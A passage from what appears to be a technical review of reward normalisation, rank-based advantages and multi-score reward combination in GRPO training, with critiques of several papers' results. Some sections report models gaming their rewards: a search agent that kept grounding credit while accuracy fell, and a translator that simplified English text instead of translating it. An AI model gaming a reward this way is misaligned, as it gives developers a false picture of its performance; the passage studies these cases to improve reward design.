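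Their formulas don't support this argument. This is an inference from the formulas, and Su and colleagues don't discuss it. They standardise the rewards within each group after applying the curve. All eight responses in a group answer the same prompt, so a dataset that averages 0.5 gains nothing over one that averages 0.12, because subtracting the group's mean removes the difference. Any rescaling also cancels, as the invariance result for group standardisation implies, so only the curve's bend can still affect the advantages.

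Near the median, the bend does little. Take a dataset with a median of 0.12 and an IQR of 0.08, and a group of four responses:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Reward after the curve | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Advantage without the curve | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantage with the curve | −1.45 | −0.38 | 0.69 | 1.14 |

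The curve slightly reduces the reward for being best and slightly increases the penalty for being worst. Its effect is much stronger on an easy prompt from the same dataset. If four responses have overlaps of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, they all lie on the flat upper part of the curve, and their advantages are −1.73, 0.54, 0.59 and 0.60. Training then discourages the worst response but hardly distinguishes an overlap of 0.4 from one of 0.6. Without the curve, the response with 0.4 would have a negative advantage. Because the median and IQR stay fixed, more responses reach this flat part as the policy improves.

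The curve would do more of what its designers want if rewards were only centred by subtracting the group's mean. Its slope at the median is $k/(4\,\text{IQR})$, so it stretches narrowly spread scores and compresses widely spread ones, and datasets would then produce updates of similar size. Giving each dataset's median the same reward would still have no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes it.

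In an ablation, Su and colleagues trained the model without the curve. Their table compares three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The reward covered only instrument boxes, action timing, video summaries and captions of marked regions, so any changes on the other tasks are side effects.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | With the curve | Without the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument boxes (overlap) | 0.177 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
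| Action timing (overlap score) | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.004 |
| Captions with start and end times (F1) | 0.165 | 0.214 | 0.002 |
| Surgical safety check (accuracy) | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.020 |
| Next action (accuracy) | 0.442 | 0.405 | 0.267 |
| Skill assessment (accuracy) | 0.218 | 0.254 | 0.234 |
| Video summaries (1 to 5) | 3.596 | 4.184 | 3.805 |
| Captions of marked regions (1 to 5) | 2.757 | 3.442 | 3.469 |

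Su and colleagues attribute the collapse to large differences in reward size, which made the optimiser focus on some tasks and neglect others. But group standardisation removes these differences, and the results don't fit a preference for easy datasets. If the optimiser had favoured CoPESD, the easy one, overlap on that dataset should have stayed near 0.5. The average over all datasets fell to 0.010, so CoPESD must have collapsed too, unless it supplied almost none of the test examples.

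The free-text tasks got better than they were before reinforcement learning. The tasks that fell almost to zero require times, coordinates or, for the safety check, three scores in a set form. This looks more like a model that has lost the habit of writing answers in the required format. (Skill assessment, which also asks for scores, held up, so the fit isn't perfect.)

One possible cause is how Su and colleagues combine rewards. For boxes and times, they multiply the content score by a format factor, which is 1 for a valid answer and 0.4 for one that a program can't read. Without the curve, an overlap of 0 makes the product 0 whether or not the answer is valid, so a group in which every response misses doesn't reward valid formatting. With the curve, an overlap of 0 becomes about 0.011 in the example above, so a valid miss earns 0.011 and an unreadable answer 0.004. If one of eight responses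 is unreadable and the other seven are valid misses, group standardisation turns this gap into advantages of −2.65 for the unreadable one and 0.38 for the rest. Removing the curve would also remove this pressure to keep the format.

The caption reward could also have changed without the curve. This reward averages a similarity score with a language-model judge's rating from 1 to 5, and the curve puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging. Without that step, the rating would count for much more than the similarity score, unless the program rescaled it in some other way. Group standardisation can't correct this imbalance because it acts only after the two scores have been added together.

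We can't tell from the formulas alone which of these explanations is right. The run also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the randomness of the model's word choices became highly unstable, so a repeat run might have gone differently. The collapse is good evidence that something in the unnormalised reward was harmful, but weak evidence for median fairness. A useful test would add the format reward to the content score instead of multiplying them, then train with and without the curve. Su and colleagues compared slopes of 2, 3 and 4 and found that the reward distributions looked nearly the same, but they report no training runs with the other slopes.

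### Ranks in place of scores

A more radical remedy discards the scores and keeps only their order. Hu and colleagues call their version Gaussian GRPO, or G2RPO. The program sorts the $G$ responses to a prompt from worst to best and gives each the advantage

$$A_i = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\operatorname{rank}(r_i) - \tfrac12}{G}\right),$$

where the worst response has rank 1. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a position in the ranking into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so that a response in the middle gets about 0. Tied responses share the average of their values. Hu and colleagues derive the formula from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. For single numbers, this comes down to sorting.

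In a group of four with no ties, the advantages are always −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. A caption grader whose scores all fall between 0.6 and 0.7 therefore has as much influence as an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. Stretching the scores, even unevenly, doesn't change the advantages as long as the order stays the same.

The obvious objection is that ranks ignore how much better one answer is than another.

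| Rewards | Group standardisation | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.60 | 1.15, 0.32, −0.32, −1.15 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.15, −0.38, −0.38, −0.38 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.15, −0.38, −0.38, −0.38 |

In the first row, one answer is perfect and the other three are almost equally bad. Group standardisation preserves this pattern. With ranks, training reinforces the answer that scored 0.12, and it discourages the one that scored 0.10 as strongly as it reinforces the perfect one. If the three low scores differ only because of noise in the grader, a large part of the update is noise. The lower rows show that ranks have the same weakness as group standardisation when the gaps between scores are tiny.

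Ranks can also favour the wrong type of answer. In the earlier example, the steady type always scores 0.6, while the riskier type scores 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 otherwise. If the policy writes both types equally often, group standardisation stops favouring the steady type when groups are very large. Even then, ranks still give the steady type an average advantage of about 0.14, because they don't reflect how far 1.0 is above 0.6.

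Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between them, and how much this matters depends on what the scores mean. A learned reward model may rank answers well even if the gaps between its scores have no fixed meaning, in which case using ranks loses little. Differences in the overlap of two boxes are meaningful, and a developer who chose overlap as a reward presumably wanted an improvement from 0.1 to 0.9 to count for more than one from 0.10 to 0.11.

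Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, use the same rank map in a method called TACE, and prove that it limits the influence of any single response. In a group of $G$, the largest possible advantage is

$$\Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2G}\right) \text{ with ranks and } \sqrt{G-1} \text{ with group standardisation.}$$

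For eight responses the limits are 1.53 and 2.65, and for 256 they are 2.89 and 15.97. Group standardisation reaches its limit, the higher number in each pair, when all the responses but one have the same score. The lower limit protects training when the differing score is a grading error. But with right-or-wrong rewards, the same pattern appears whenever the policy solves a hard problem once in eight attempts, and that correct response is often the most useful one in the batch.

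The cap therefore shifts weight away from hard problems. With ranks, a group of eight with four right answers gets 2.0 times the weight of a group with only one. This ratio is between those for group standardisation (1.5) and centring only (2.3).

Both papers claim that ranks give every task updates of equal size. Chen and colleagues prove this only for continuous rewards, where ties never occur, and for the whole distribution of rewards, not for a small group. Right-or-wrong rewards produce many ties, and sharing values among tied responses shrinks the advantages. For groups of eight, the average squared advantage works out as follows:

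| Group of eight | Group standardisation | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different scores | 1 | 0.85 |
| Four right, four wrong | 1 | 0.59 |
| One right, seven wrong | 1 | 0.34 |

So when a batch mixes box overlaps with maths problems, ranks give the maths less weight than group standardisation does. That mixture is the one Hu and colleagues use to motivate their method. (Chen and colleagues also give two different rules for ties. Their main text averages the values of tied responses, while their proof for right-or-wrong rewards averages the ranks first. Under the second rule, the advantages don't quite cancel, and a group with one success in eight has a mean of about 0.05.)

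### What the rank experiments support

Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on part of the data from *OneThinker*, starting from the same base model. Their ablation has no row for ordinary GRPO, but they list its scores for each benchmark elsewhere. The second column of scores shows the averages of these for each type of task.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Ranks only | Full method |
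|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 71.3 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| Maths | 59.2 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Charts | 69.9 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| Finding objects | 87.1 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Documents | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 60.9 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.6 |

The rank map adds about 0.8 points on average over ordinary GRPO. The full method also rewards responses of a suitable length for each task and keeps the randomness of the policy within limits, and these two additions contribute another 1.1 points. Hu and colleagues credit the rank map with the largest part of the improvement, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained model, and most of that gain comes from ordinary GRPO. Maths is the only task on which ranks did worse than GRPO. We would expect this from the smaller advantages for tied scores, though a difference of 0.3 points could easily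 be chance.

In the same results, the ordinary GRPO model that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 65.1 on maths, compared with 63.4 for the finished *OneThinker* model, which used EMA-GRPO. On charts, it averaged 72.7 against 68.5, and on general questions the two were level. The training recipes differed in several ways, including an imitation stage that only *OneThinker* had, so this isn't a fair test of EMA-GRPO. But it suggests that other training choices can matter at least as much as reward scaling.

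The results for TACE are mixed. Besides applying the rank map, it redistributes each response's advantage among its tokens. In a successful response, it gives more credit to tokens that become more probable when the model is given the reference answer, while keeping the average unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent on five sets of questions about images.

| Training | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | ZeroBench | WeMath |
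|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 73.8 | 47.4 | 19.8 | 54.1 |
| GRPO | 65.1 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 22.6 | 56.6 |
| Ranks only | 65.3 | 77.6 | 52.8 | – | – |
| TACE | 68.7 | 80.6 | 56.6 | 18.9 | 45.6 |

TACE has the best scores on the first three benchmarks, including against four other methods listed in the paper. On the last two, it scores below the untrained model, by 8.5 points on WeMath. Chen and colleagues suggest that correct answers may have been too rare there, or that the reference answer gave too little information about which tokens mattered. The ablation can't settle this because it covers only the three benchmarks on which TACE succeeded.

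The GRPO scores come from another group's paper, so differences in the training setup could account for some of the gap. Chance could also account for some of it. When Chen and colleagues continued training three times for 40 steps, changing only the random seed, accuracy on a sample of 262 WeMath questions ranged from 74.4% to 78.6%. The ranks-only model beats GRPO by less than those 4.2 points on all three benchmarks where both have scores.

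More importantly, this experiment didn't mix different kinds of reward. The training set consisted of visual reasoning questions that a smaller model had failed in four attempts. The results may provide some evidence about capping advantages on hard questions, but very little about balancing rewards for captions, boxes and maths.

### Equal scale and equal importance

Even if every task had advantages of the same size, some tasks would shape the policy more than others, partly because they have more prompts. Su and colleagues' full dataset has about 210,000 captions of marked regions and about 1,000 skill assessments. Drawing prompts from it at random would produce about 210 caption updates for every skill-assessment update, whatever the reward scale. Su and colleagues therefore built a smaller, more balanced version of about 51,500 examples and used it for most of their experiments.

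Filtering can upset such a balance during training. *OneThinker* and Hu and colleagues both discard groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, which mostly affects right-or-wrong tasks. Suppose a developer draws equal numbers of maths and time-span prompts, and the filter discards half of the maths groups but none of the others. If the program refills the batch with new prompts in the same proportions and filters those too, only a third of the groups it trains on will be maths.

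Response length also affects how much a response counts, because the optimiser applies a response's advantage to each of its tokens. Hu and colleagues' objective averages over the tokens of each response, so a long derivation and a short list of coordinates count equally. The objective printed by Su and colleagues adds up the tokens without dividing, so a 40-word caption contributes several times as many terms as a five-word time span. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by length, so a developer who switches to it to change the reward scale also gives long answers more weight.

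A developer may not want all tasks to have equal importance. Training on one task can improve performance on others, so a task may deserve more weight for that benefit than for its own score, and measures of reward spread don't capture the benefit. When *OneThinker* left out the training data for finding events in time, tracking fell from 73.0 to 67.2 and accuracy on video questions fell from 61.1% to 59.5%. Leaving out questions about images lowered accuracy on video questions even further, to 58.2%.

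It is therefore better to set the importance of a task separately, after matching the scales:

$$A_i = w_\tau\,\frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\sigma_\tau}.$$

The developer can choose the weight $w_\tau$ by comparing short runs on held-out examples of every task. The weight can also account for unreliable graders. If a grader marks the same captions twice, the scores might typically change by 0.05, which is as much as they differ within a group. Dividing by 0.05 would then give that noise the same influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer in maths. A lower weight reduces the noise's influence until the developer has a better grader.

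## Combining several scores for one answer

A developer may want a single response to be correct, follow a set format, stay within a length limit and read well. Each of these qualities can have its own grader, but the optimiser needs one advantage per response. The usual solution is a weighted sum,

$$r_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_{k,i},$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the score of response $i$ on quality $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the developer chose. A rubric adds up its criteria in the same way, but one judge marks them all on similar scales. Here one score may be a pass or fail from a program and another an unbounded number from a reward model.

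### How the spread of a score changes its weight

Subtracting the group's mean removes the average of every score, so a score influences the update only through its differences within the group. Its real influence is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express this as a correlation. For large groups and uncorrelated scores, the correlation between score $k$ and the advantage is

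$$\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}.$$

If a developer gives equal weight to two uncorrelated scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the combined score are 0.20 and 0.98. The first score then has little effect on training.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They scored the translations with BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, a measure of how easy Japanese text is to read. The jReadability scores varied more between responses. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

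| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | Sum, group standardisation | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Sum, centring only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | Sum, group standardisation | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | Sum, centring only | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
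| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With the plain sum, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it rewrote a sentence about technology in simpler English instead of translating it, which earned 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy. MO-GRPO, which puts the scores on the same scale before adding them, avoided this. The Qwen result is harder to explain, because MO-GRPO hardly changed either score, yet the judge strongly preferred its translations.

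### Standardising each score first

MO-GRPO standardises each score within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

Ichihara and colleagues give every score a weight of 1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose the weights. It also divides the result by the standard deviation of all advantages in the batch, so that adding another score doesn't enlarge the updates.

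Suppose the policy writes two responses, which two graders mark pass or fail on different criteria. The first response meets neither criterion. If the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it meets both, they are 0 and 2. With only two responses, group standardisation ignores the size of the gap, so summing first gives −1 and +1 in both cases and meeting the second criterion adds nothing. Standardising each score first gives −1 and +1 when the second response meets one criterion, and −2 and +2 when it meets both. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 because they use $G-1$ in the standard deviation.)

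Liu and colleagues argue that summing scores before standardising them discards useful distinctions, and they count how many different advantages each method can produce. But more distinct values aren't necessarily better ones, and one of their examples doesn't work. Three responses earn 1, 1, 0 on the first score and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so summing first gives no signal, and they say GDPO would give one. But the standardised scores are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41, which cancel exactly. Two equally weighted scores always cancel this way when the totals are all the same.

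Standardising each score first can also penalise a trivial failure heavily. If one of eight responses fails a trivial format check, its standardised format score is $-\sqrt{7}$, or −2.65. The table shows the advantages, before any scaling across the batch, when four of the eight responses are right and the one that fails the format check is among those four.

| Response | Sum first, equal weights | Each first, equal weights | Sum first, format weight 0.1 | Each first, format weight 0.1 |
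|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, valid format (3) | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Right, invalid format (1) | −0.77 | −1.65 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Wrong, valid format (4) | −0.77 | −0.62 | −1.00 | −0.96 |

Standardising the scores before combining them with equal weights discourages the right answer with a formatting error more than twice as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer. A format weight of 0.1 fixes this. The developer therefore still has to choose weights, even though Ichihara and colleagues present automatic scaling as a way to avoid manual tuning.

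Standardising each score before weighting and summing preserves the developer's weights even when the responses differ on only one score. The advantage is clearest when all eight answers are wrong and one also fails the format check, which has a weight of 0.1. If the program sums the weighted scores first, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, and that response gets −2.65. If it standardises each score first and then applies the weight, the response gets −0.26.

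### How much the order matters in practice

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools. They scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Sum, group standardisation | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Sum, centring only | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

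They attribute the 0% to instability that removing the division can cause. A simpler explanation may be that correctness dominates the sum, since it can differ by up to 6 points between two responses and format by only 1. When all the correctness scores in a group tie, group standardisation scales the remaining format differences to unit standard deviation, whereas centring leaves their size unchanged. A larger format weight might therefore have prevented the 0% result in the run with centring only, but the paper doesn't test this.

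The maths experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with a summed reward in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all 15. The claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is therefore fair for length but too strong for accuracy. The programming experiments added a third score for code that runs without errors. Programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs.

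In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) use the same rule to train a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars. The rule improved accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points compared with summing a format score and a correctness score.

The largest effect comes from image captions. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to three scores: the share of a caption's statements that the image supports, the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers, and the quality of the caption's language. They tested the captions for correct and complete detail (DCScore), tested their usefulness in answering questions (CaptionQA), and compared them with other captions (CapArena).

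| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Each score standardised first | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Sum first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Each first, without the language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Summing the scores first made the model worse than it was before training. Two comparisons seem to use the same setup, which scored −12.0 on CapArena in one and −19.0 in the other. Results therefore vary between runs, but not by enough to explain a drop to −71.8. The short captions may help explain the drop. A short caption contains fewer statements that can be wrong, and the model also drifted towards short captions in two runs that didn't penalise them.

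The last row shows why the third score was included. Without it, the captions became slightly more informative, but they were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's and much less pleasant to read.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested their method on an artificial problem in which three scores measured nearly the same quality with very different amounts of random noise. Their method learned fastest, but the problem favoured it because the score with the widest spread was the noisiest. When a score varies widely because the responses differ in quality, equalising the spreads discards useful information.

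### Statistics fixed before training

A developer can avoid magnifying a rare format slip by measuring the spread of each score once, before training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, call this reference-frozen normalisation. They run the starting policy on a large set of prompts, record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each score, and then use these values throughout training:

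$$\tilde{r}_k = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

The limit $\delta$ is 5, for example. The program adds the weighted results and passes the total to GRPO. The fixed mean cancels within each group unless a score reaches the limit. The fixed standard deviation does not cancel, so a score's influence within a group is proportional to its weight times the ratio of its current spread to its original spread. As the policy learns the format, the format scores vary less and their influence fades.

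Rare behaviour can still get too much weight. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's responses include a useful image search, which earns a score of 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, so a success is almost 10 standard deviations above the mean, which the limit reduces to 5. The gap between success and failure is then 5.1, compared with 2 for a check that half the responses pass. The final group standardisation still cancels the weights when only one score differs.

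Xu and colleagues first tried to make every score contribute equally by adjusting the weights during training. They measured each score's contribution as its weighted average's share of the total. The weights and scores oscillated, and the model stopped calling for image searches midway through training. Xu and colleagues blame the method for ignoring how hard each skill is to learn. The measure may also be at fault. GRPO cancels averages, so a score with a high average can have no influence on the update. The normalised scores also start with averages near zero, which makes their shares of the total unstable.

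Their final method starts from the developer's weights and multiplies each by three factors that change during training. The first rises when a score is far below its target. The second rises when the policy performs poorly on that score, to protect safety, and the third falls when the score correlates with others. In a blind comparison on 100 hard medical cases, doctors preferred this version 32 times and the equal-contribution version 15 times, with 53 ties. It made 9 severe errors, compared with 21 for the equal-contribution version. Both versions used the frozen statistics, so the comparison tests the changing weights, not the normalisation.

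### Quantiles and overlapping scores

Combining two scores that measure nearly the same quality counts that quality twice. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) present RDPO, a two-step method intended to correct both this double counting and the large advantages that standardisation gives to lone outliers.

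The first step resembles ranking but keeps some information about how far apart the responses are. The program sorts a group's scores and computes, for each neighbouring pair,

$$\text{gap}_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1}-r_j}{\beta s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the interquartile range of that score in the whole batch and $\beta$ controls the compression. It spaces the responses between 0 and 1 in proportion to these gaps and then converts their positions to points on a bell curve. Take the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, with $\beta s = 0.25$. The last gap is eight times as large as each of the others before compression and 4.3 times as large after it. With plain ranks all three would be equal.

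Because the program divides the gaps by their total, a group with scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same advantages as one with 0, 0, 0 and 1. The method limits the influence of outliers, but a tiny difference can still cause an update.

The second step, called whitening, multiplies the vector of advantages $A$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is a running estimate of how the scores vary together. The results are then roughly uncorrelated, and the program adds them up. For two scores with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, this comes to

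$$\frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}.$$

Whitening two such scores therefore only rescales their sum, without changing their relative weights. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, three of the four tasks had exactly two scores. If their variances were similar, whitening mainly changed how much each task counted relative to the others. With three scores, whitening can also change the scores' relative weights. If two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent of both, each of the correlated scores gets a weight of 0.75 and the third keeps a weight of 1.

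RDPO is designed to make the scores contribute equally and has no step for applying the developer's own weights. A developer could apply them after whitening, but each whitened score is a mixture of the original scores, so a weight would no longer apply to a single quality.

On a small model, RDPO raised instruction-following accuracy (IFEval) to 83.6%, compared with 78.6% for GDPO and 76.5% for a plain sum. Either step alone gave more than 81%. But the score on a creative-writing test fell from 30.1 before training to 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. On the much larger LongCat-Flash, the score on the same test rose from 70.6 to 82.5 with a plain sum and to 89.0 with RDPO. The larger experiment had no GDPO run, so RDPO's improvement over the plain sum could come from scaling the scores separately, which GDPO also does, or from the steps that only RDPO has.

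### When good style should not make up for a wrong answer

All these methods add scores, so strengths can make up for faults, as they can in a rubric. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short one earns another 1. A short wrong answer then ties with a long correct one. A gate prevents this by paying a secondary score only when the main score reaches a threshold $t$:

$$r_{\text{secondary}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{secondary}} & \text{if } r_{\text{main}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

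With the gate, both kinds of wrong answer earn 0, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2.

Liu and colleagues first tried to favour correctness over brevity by lowering the weight of the length score. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference, and only 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. Their explanation is that training improves the easier score first. For GDPO, the size of the penalty may also matter. In their groups of 16, the only overlong response in a group gets $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.87, from the length score. At a weight of 0.5 this is still −1.94, which outweighs the +1 that a correct answer gets when half the group is correct. At 0.25 it shrinks to −0.97.

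The gate worked better. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a set of competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Sum first, with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model's accuracy, and it kept most responses short. With the gate, lowering the length weight also steadily relaxed the limit.

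A gate gives no signal when every answer is wrong. This is acceptable for length, but a policy that can't yet write a readable answer needs a reward for format before it can earn one for correctness. A gate can also give correctness more weight than the developer intended. If all the correct answers in a group are short, the gated length score equals the correctness score, so GDPO counts correctness twice.

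A gate that sets penalties to zero for wrong answers can make a wrong answer score higher than a partly correct one. For example, a partly correct answer that passes the gate with a main score of 0.3 and penalties of 0.4 scores −0.1, while a wrong answer scores 0.

A gate can lower a score without reducing it to zero. In the RDPO experiments, Bai and colleagues capped a response's reward-model score at its rubric score if the rubric score was below 0.5. A polished response that earned 0.3 on the rubric and 0.9 from the reward model therefore got 0.3 for both.

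Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) introduced a smoother alternative in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They change each reward-model score $r_k$ before adding:

$$u_k = \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})}}.$$

For a reward model trained on pairwise choices, the fraction is the probability that people would prefer the response to one with the reference score $r_k^{\text{ref}}$. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the comparisons are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every quality, so it behaves like a logical AND.

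Suppose one response scores 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for safety, while another equals the reference on both. The plain sums are 1 and 0, so the first response ranks higher. The transformed sums are −3.07 and −1.39, so the second ranks higher. This change in ranking depends on the logarithm. *MedGRPO* later passed two caption scores through S-shaped curves and averaged the results without taking logarithms. With the curve used here, such an average would rate the two responses almost equally, at 0.51 and 0.50.

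The program must apply the transformation before it adds the scores. Ranking the responses separately on each quality afterwards would undo the transformation, because ranks keep only the order. Standardising each $u_k$ within the group would keep the curve's shape but change the balance between the qualities, and the total would no longer be the logarithm of a probability. The gates in the later GRPO experiments are a simpler way to require correctness, but they give no extra credit for exceeding the threshold and depend heavily on where it is set.

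### A search agent with five scores

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes what happened to a model that answers questions by searching. With a reward for correct answers alone, it stopped improving early. Replacing exact match with F1 helped, but the model still answered from memory or ignored what it had found. Verma therefore used a linear sum of five scores:

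$$R = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid calls}.$$

Grounding compares the answer's words with the retrieved passages. The penalties cover repeated searches, tool calls that a program can't parse, and the number of searches.

At step 500, the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward was about 0.50 and the grounding measure about 88%. At step 1,302 the responses reached the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

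Verma explains that the model had learned to look like a good searcher, because every part of the sum gives reward whether or not the answer is right. The formula supports this, since a wrong answer that borrows its wording from one retrieved passage earns the grounding credit and hardly any penalty. Verma also says that the model learned to "search a lot", but the log shows about one query per question at step 1,000. The penalties encourage a single query, which is often too few for questions that combine several facts.

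A large enough weight on F1 would stop any wrong answer from outscoring a fully correct one. But when all the answers in a group are equally wrong, the secondary scores determine the direction of the update, whatever positive weights they have. Verma is therefore partly right that the fault lay in the form of the reward and that changing the weights would only have moved the problem.

Verma's remedy was a correctness gate based on the SiLU (or Swish) function, which multiplies a number by an S-shaped curve. A smooth gate avoids a sudden jump at a threshold. For example, a developer could multiply the secondary scores by $1/(1+e^{-10(F_1-0.5)})$, so that they count for 5% of their value at an F1 of 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.8.

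Removing the secondary scores did not solve the problem either. Verma reports that a run trained on F1 alone collapsed, while one trained on the reward with several parts did not, and that the model called its tools far too often without rewards for behaviour. Because training collapsed even without the four exploitable scores, the linear sum is less likely to be the sole cause of the earlier collapse. The fall in accuracy between steps 500 and 1,000 is better evidence of reward hacking than the collapse that followed.

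Some of the agent's mistakes had nothing to do with the reward. Letting it search over four turns raised its accuracy by about 15 points on questions that need several searches. Before adding a sixth score, it helps to check whether the setup lets the model do what the first five reward.

Verma also tried GDPO on the agent and says it failed. Liu and colleagues report gains from GDPO, but they trained on two or three scores, while Verma's agent had five. If five uncorrelated scores have equal weight, correctness has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with the advantage, compared with 0.71 when there are two. A repeated search also raises both the cost and redundancy penalties, so standardising them separately would give frugality extra weight. These possible explanations follow from the formula, and testing them would take runs with different weights.

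Verma worked alone with one or a few GPUs, and warns in the guide about small tests because an evaluation on 36 questions ranked models differently from one on 500. Liu and colleagues averaged their tool-calling results over five runs and compared the methods on several models and tasks, so their evidence for GDPO is much stronger than Verma's one failed trial. The trial is still a useful caution for anyone with a long list of secondary scores, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

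## When the grader makes mistakes

A reward can fail even when its criteria are sound, because the grader may misapply them. The warfarin rubric gives 5 points for explaining that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. If the judge gives those points to a response that only says "be careful with painkillers", training reinforces the vague warning as much as it would the explanation. The damage from such mistakes depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

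### Random errors and learnable ones

Suppose a grader marks answers right or wrong. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_-$. On average, wrong answers then earn $\rho_+$ and right answers earn $1-\rho_-$, so the difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. One that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7, and with centring only, the training signal shrinks to 70% of its full size. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, explains that this holds for random errors, which depend only on whether the response is right. With random errors, training moves in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive. At zero it has no direction, and below zero it makes the policy worse.

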